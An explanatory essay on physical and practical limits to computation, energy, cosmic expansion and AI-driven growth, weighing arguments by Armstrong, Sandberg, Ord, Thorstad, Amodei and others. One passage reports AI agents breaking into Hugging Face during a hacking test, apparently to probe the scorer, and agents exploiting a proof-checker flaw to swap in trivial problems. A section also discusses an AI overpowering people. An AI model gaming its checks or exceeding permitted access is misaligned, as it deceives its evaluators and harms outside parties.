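*Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, proposes taking the material from Mercury, which is rich in metal, has weak gravity and gets strong sunlight. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, about the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. That is enough for simple mirrors that concentrate sunlight on power stations.

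The plan relies on exponential growth. The first collectors power the machines that dig up Mercury and launch the material for more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that

- the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful energy;
- a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material off the planet;
- half of the material is usable;
- turning it into working collectors takes five years;
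- the process begins with one square kilometre of collectors.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector would supply about 300 watts for launching material. Launching a kilogram to escape velocity takes nine million joules, so each square metre could launch about a tonne a year, enough for some 135 square metres of new collector. Because of the five-year delay, growth is slow at first and then extremely fast. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that the machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

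This is exploratory engineering, and its least certain assumption is that automated factories could do all the work, including making more factories. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, even on Earth. Heat is also a problem. Lifting all of Mercury takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and on these assumptions processing and losses take nine times as much. If the energy for processing and losses ended up as heat on the planet, it would be more than enough to vaporise the rock. A surface the size of Mercury's at 1,000 K would take about 120,000 years to radiate it away. The 31-year timetable could work only if nearly all the processing took place in orbit, or if the machines wasted far less energy than Armstrong and Sandberg assumed.

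A much slower project would still be quick by astronomical standards, and it would not need to use the whole planet. Even a millionth of the full swarm would capture about 2,000 times as much sunlight as reaches the Earth.

### The reachable universe

Beyond the Sun, the speed of light begins to limit growth. *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that if energy use grew 2 per cent a year, people would need the output of every star in the Milky Way within 2,500 years. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so no one could reach most of those stars in time.

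Nachtrieb and Smith show where exponential growth has to stop. If stars are spread evenly, the energy available to an expanding civilisation is proportional to the volume it occupies. For that volume to grow at a rate r, its radius X must grow at rX/3, which cannot exceed the speed of light. The largest possible radius is therefore

X = 3c/r

If the energy supply grows by 2.3 per cent a year, expansion at the speed of light can sustain that rate only until the occupied region reaches a radius of 130 light years. After that, the supply can grow no faster than the cube of time, and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

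The expansion of space sets the outermost limit on how far an intelligent system could reach. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal leaving the Earth today could only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, because the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord calls everything inside this sphere the affectable universe. Astronomers can see much further, to 46.4 billion light years, because the light they see set out when the galaxies were closer. The affectable universe contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe, and it keeps shrinking.

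Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, only the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies bound to it by gravity will still be within reach. These limits assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord says this is not settled, and that the limits would need to be recalculated if the acceleration stopped.

### Waiting for a colder universe

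A civilisation that can't get more energy might still do more computation with the energy it has. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase more bits in colder surroundings. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible should gather its resources and then lie dormant until the universe had cooled. They offer this as a possible reason why nobody has seen any aliens.

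The coldest place to send waste heat is the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now at about 2.7 K and cools as space expands. This cooling has a limit because accelerating expansion produces its own radiation at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The Big Bang radiation will fall below this temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, and waiting any longer would gain nothing. Each joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as today. By this reckoning, converting the Earth's mass into energy at that time would allow more erasures than converting the mass of the whole observable universe would now.

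The argument would still partly apply to reversible computers, since they too have to erase bits when they correct errors. But a civilisation might have reason to start sooner, because after 270 billion years, at 10⁻⁸ K, quantum effects would cause more errors than heat does, and further cooling would no longer make memory more reliable. The gain by then would be a factor of about 300 million.

In a 2019 comment, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel rejected the argument for waiting. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that a computer must get rid of its entropy by heating the background radiation, but Bennett, Hanson and Riedel pointed out that it can transfer the entropy to anything not yet maximally disordered. For example, a gas confined to half of its container can take up one bit of entropy per molecule, at any temperature, by spreading into the other half. Sandberg and colleagues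 had noted that such an ordered store could be used to erase bits, but they expected that making one would take work unless it occurred naturally. According to Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, a great many occur naturally, because most of the matter in today's universe is far from its most disordered state. A civilisation would lose nothing by using these stores now instead of waiting, and the background temperature would matter only after they had run out.

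## What the room for improvement implies for superintelligence

Computers could become millions of times more energy-efficient before reaching the Landauer limit, and the Sun could power vastly more of them than people run today. People often argue from this that AI could become almost unimaginably capable. This assumes that AI systems will be able to use most of this room for improvement, that their intelligence will grow in proportion to their computing power, and that greater intelligence will let them achieve correspondingly more in the world. Physics shows only that the room for improvement exists, so evidence for these assumptions has to come from computer science, economics and the history of research.

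### From 13 to 33 orders of magnitude

Forethought measures all the room for improvement as effective compute. The gains from better software, better chips and more chips multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up.

| Source of improvement | Forethought's estimate | Total so far | Total using the ranges in earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 13 | 7–17 |
| Chip efficiency | 6 | 19 | 9–23.5 |
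| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 24 | 13.5–28.5 |
| More chips, with all the Sun's light | 9 | 33 | 22.5–37.5 |

Forethought treats these totals as ceilings on different kinds of "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI. The ceiling is 13 orders of magnitude if AI improves only its own software, 19 if it also designs better chips, and 24 or 33 if AI and robots build the chips as well. The last column combines 7 to 17 orders of magnitude for software, 2 to 6.5 for chip efficiency and 4.5 to 5 for chip production on Earth. Software is by far the most uncertain part. Forethought leaves out human constraints, and says that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit.

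The totals also don't show how soon anyone could achieve these gains. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment in it 2.5-fold and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. At these rates, software would take 27 years to gain 13 orders of magnitude. Investment would grow by five orders of magnitude in 13 years, but it would then be hundreds of times larger than the present world economy. Chip production could therefore expand that far only if the economy also grew enormously, for example through factories that copy themselves.

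### More computing is not the same as more intelligence

The past decade gives some sense of what 13 orders of magnitude might mean. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. With software efficiency also tripling each year, effective compute grows by almost 11 orders of magnitude in ten years. In 2016 the most celebrated AI system, AlphaGo, could only play Go. AI systems now write software and mathematical proofs. But nobody has measured any one ability over that whole range, because the systems of 2016 would have scored zero on a test hard enough for today's.

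Researchers have measured prediction error over a fairly wide range. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average error in predicting text fell roughly as

C^(−0.05)

where C is the computing used to train it. Each tenfold increase in C therefore cut the error by 11 per cent. Some of their trends held over seven orders of magnitude. If this one held for another 13, the error would fall by 78 per cent, but it must level off at some point because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. It is also unclear what a given fall in error means for ability. A small one might separate a model that can complete a long proof from one that makes a mistake halfway through.

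The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, exponential growth in computing had brought only linear gains in performance. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

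This is a good reason not to read 13 orders of magnitude of effective compute as 13 orders of magnitude of intelligence. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score 10^(D/400) times the opponent's. If a program gained 100 points with every tenfold increase in computing, 13 such increases would add 1,300 points, and its expected score against the original version would be about 1,800 times the original's. The ratio of expected scores would have grown exponentially while the rating grew linearly. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, so Thorstad's evidence cannot settle how much a superintelligence could do.

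François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of puzzles for testing AI, doubts that intelligence can grow without limit. In remarks quoted on Noahpinion, he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder. In his view, intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill, and very intelligent people may already be fairly close to the best possible ratio. He accepts that machines would still have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory.

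AIXI, a theoretical learner devised by Marcus Hutter, reaches such a bound. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. If the shortest program that describes the source of a bit sequence is K bits long, the expected squared errors of AIXI's predictions add up to at most about 0.35K over all time. Even AIXI makes mistakes until it has seen enough data. No computer can run it, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and nobody knows how close a practical system could come to it.

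More computing could also be useful for running more copies of a system, even if no single copy became more intelligent. If computing grew tenfold a year, after a decade it could run ten billion copies for every one today, more than the number of people alive. Even if investment stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, computing work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years. Human organisations achieve more than individuals partly because their members specialise. It is unknown whether millions of nearly identical AI systems would gain as much from working together, and this probably depends on how well the task divides into parts.

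### What a superintelligence could not do

Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and list six kinds of limit:

- *Fundamental physics.* The speed of light, the Landauer limit and the bounds on computing speed and memory would still apply.
- *Real time.* Nobody can hurry an experiment on a living body, an economy or the weather if it is too complex to simulate accurately.
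- *Physical manipulation.* Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but cannot exist in a finite space or with finite energy, and building the others takes time and materials.
- *Ignorance.* Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit what a system can predict and control.
- *Complexity.* Some problems take too many steps to solve exactly on any computer.
- *Logic.* No program can answer every question about programs or prove every true statement about whole numbers.

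The list rules out omnipotence, but little follows from it about any particular achievement. Genewein and colleagues admit that it does not show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Chess illustrates why, since no computer will ever play it provably perfectly, yet ordinary ones beat every human player. A useful negative result would have to show that even good approximate solutions are infeasible, and few such results exist. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation that takes little computation can be may be to find one and run it.

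### Which obstacles come first

More ordinary obstacles could slow AI down well before it reaches any of these limits. Genewein and colleagues discuss seven, along with a possible way to overcome each.

| Obstacle | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate themselves |
| Money, chips and energy run short | Income from AI, and more efficient software and hardware |
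| Present neural networks turn out to be inadequate | New methods, perhaps found with the help of AI |
| Research gets harder | More and better AI researchers |
| AI cannot form concepts that people lack | Learning from experiments, or very large groups of AI systems |
| No reliable tests of superhuman ability | AI systems that write tests and watch each other |
| Governments or the public slow AI down | Commercial and military competition |

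They leave open how much each of these obstacles matters. The shortage of data will probably come first, since an estimate they cite has high-quality text running out later this decade. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can get worse. But the Go program AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself, by searching many moves ahead and then training on the results. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. In fields without such a clear result, AI systems can still produce unlimited data, but someone has to determine which of it is good.

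Genewein and colleagues therefore regard testing as one of the most plausible barriers to AI that improves itself. People cannot easily judge work that is better than their own, and automatic tests have flaws that a capable system may find. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that investigated the attack, thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In another experiment, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference discovered that a flaw in the proof checker let them replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, but some agents then warned the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. This suggests that AI systems could help to police each other if they had the means.

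The claim that AI may be unable to form new concepts comes from Alexander Lerchner, another co-author. He and his colleagues imagine a language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think this model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If they are right, AI would have to develop new concepts through experiments, and the speed of experiments, rather than of computers, would limit progress. Nobody has run this test at full scale, because far too little text survives from before Newton.

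### When thinking is not the slow part

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how little is gained by speeding up only part of a job. If a share p of the original time goes to work that becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, one of which is spent waiting for cells to grow. If all the other work became ten times faster, the whole project would become 5.3 times faster. If the other work became 100 times faster, the project would become 9.2 times faster, and with the 10,000-fold advantage in thinking speed that Yudkowsky and Soares calculate, 9.99 times faster. Even infinitely fast thought could not make the project more than ten times faster, because the year of waiting would remain. Thorstad uses the same argument against explosive growth in AI itself, where the slow steps might include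 building chip factories and power stations.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a related argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows from economics the idea that adding more of one input helps only until another runs short. In his example, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He names five factors that could limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints imposed by people (such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials), and the laws of physics. The need for data limits particle physicists, who have plenty of clever theories but lack the data to choose between them.

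Amdahl's formula is exact for a fixed list of steps, but a better thinker could change the list. A laboratory that runs a hundred week-long experiments one after another needs almost two years. It could finish in a week by running them all at once, if it had enough equipment and no experiment depended on another's result. A better thinker might also need fewer experiments. Twenty experiments with two possible outcomes each could in principle single out one of a million explanations, though few research programmes come anywhere near that efficiency.

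Better ideas can shorten even the slowest step in medicine, the clinical trial. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Amodei argues that trials take so long partly because most new drugs barely work, and notes that regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines within months. But proving directly that a treatment keeps people healthy for 20 years takes 20 years, although researchers may find a blood test that predicts the result much sooner.

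Amodei expects intelligence to get around more of these obstacles over time, but never the laws of physics. He predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. This tenfold speedup equals the maximum in the cell example, although he did not derive it from Amdahl's law. It would be a spectacular change, but it is tiny compared with 13 orders of magnitude.

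### Whether a small lead is enough

In the online companion to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a strong advantage in one or two abilities may be enough to defeat everyone else. They avoid the question of how much a superintelligence could achieve in total. They cite the Spanish conquistadors as one of many groups that used a modest lead in technology and planning to dominate others. If they are right, the distance to the physical limits hardly matters, because an AI could overpower people long before approaching those limits.

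Amdahl's law is a weaker objection to this argument than to forecasts of very fast science. In a contest, both sides face the same delays while cells grow and factories are built, and the side that plans better in the meantime still gains. The conquistadors are a poor example of superior intelligence because their brains were no better than the Aztecs'. They had steel, horses and ships, and they benefited from smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies. An AI would similarly need tools and cooperation, and its opponents might have AI systems of their own. The example does show that a small group can overthrow a much larger power with technology far from its limits.

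### Two models of growth

Vinding draws a different lesson from these cases. He distinguishes individual cognitive ability from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In one model of growth, human cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck, and once machines surpass it, the economy may double within months or weeks. In the other, cognitive ability is one bottleneck among many, alongside mines, power stations, instruments and machine tools. Machines that surpass people in every mental task would then keep growth going at about its present rate.

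He favours the second model and offers several pieces of evidence, though he regards each as weak. Human brains have not grown in the past 20,000 years, and some early groups may have had brains 15 to 20 per cent larger than ours, so better tools and culture must explain most of the progress since then. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet growth in the world economy fell from over 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s.

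The slowdown is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amdahl's law leads us to expect something similar under both models. If computers did half of all work infinitely fast, the whole would become only twice as fast. If they did 90 per cent, it would become ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. Most of the gain comes at the end, so we cannot infer from the modest effects so far what full automation would do. Vinding's better point is that much of the remaining work is physical. His model would fail if robots could do that work too and build more robots, so the doubling time of factories matters more to this dispute than any limit on computing.

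### Hammond's and Thorstad's objections

The economist Samuel Hammond expects AI to accelerate science, but doubts that it could make the world economy grow by 30 per cent a year for long. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he examines a model that predicts such growth. If machines can replace workers, output Y depends only on technology A and the stock of machines K:

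Y = AK^α

If α is 1, each new machine adds as much as the last, and an economy that reinvests a fixed share of its output can keep growing exponentially. If α is even slightly smaller, growth eventually fades. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reply that a larger economy also does more research. If technology rises with research effort to the power of 0.32, doubling both machines and research multiplies output by 2^(α + 0.32). Output therefore more than doubles when α exceeds 0.68, and growth accelerates.

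Hammond doubts that the figure of 0.32 would hold after a very large increase in the number of AI researchers. He also doubts that increasing returns in one business add up to increasing returns for a whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it expands, but people get tired of pizza, and better ways of making it do little to improve how hamburgers are made. Like some of Binder's critics, he also doubts that people would want so much output, since even the rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy it. Weak consumer demand would not limit what an AI system or a government built for its own purposes, so this argument applies better to economic growth than to capability.

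Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and only a huge increase in spending kept Moore's law going. Thorstad stresses that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AI systems doing research would encounter it too.

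Genewein and colleagues accept the trend but point out that AI researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. At tenfold growth in effective compute, running 18 times as many would take little more than a year at the same cost. A simple model shows where the disagreement lies. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research effort, and suppose that S grows at the rate

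kR^λ / S^β

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k is a constant. If AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more researchers, so R rises in proportion to S and the growth rate becomes kS^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Thorstad is right that using AI researchers does not reduce β. Whether progress speeds up then depends on λ, which will be lower if the AI researchers all have to wait for experiments on a limited number of chips.

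Extrapolating past trends is a poor way to settle this. Thorstad mentions a model from 1960 in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They conclude that disputes about how far AI will transform society rest more on beliefs about technological change than on technical facts. That is true of many of these arguments, but economists could measure λ, β and the share of research that consists of waiting.

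### What AI-driven research has achieved so far

The most striking results of 2025 and 2026 come from work that needs little or no contact with the physical world. Besides the claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Genewein and colleagues list a proof by OpenAI about the equations of fluid flow and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. AI systems have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Thinking takes up nearly all the time in such work, and a computer can often check the result, so Amdahl's law allows a very large speed-up. When a computer can't check the result, human review becomes the slow step.

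In 2025 Google reported that its AI system AlphaEvolve had made an important part of the program that trains its Gemini models 23 per cent faster. This shortened the training run by 1 per cent, which implies that the part had taken about a twentieth of the time. AI systems can now find many such improvements, but the rest of the process limits how much each one helps. These results are too few to show whether AI research as a whole is speeding up, or slowing down as ideas get harder to find.

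In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist took two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade reaching the same conclusion and had not yet published it, although an earlier paper of theirs contained part of the answer. Penadés told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved them years of work. They would still have had to grow the bacteria to test it.
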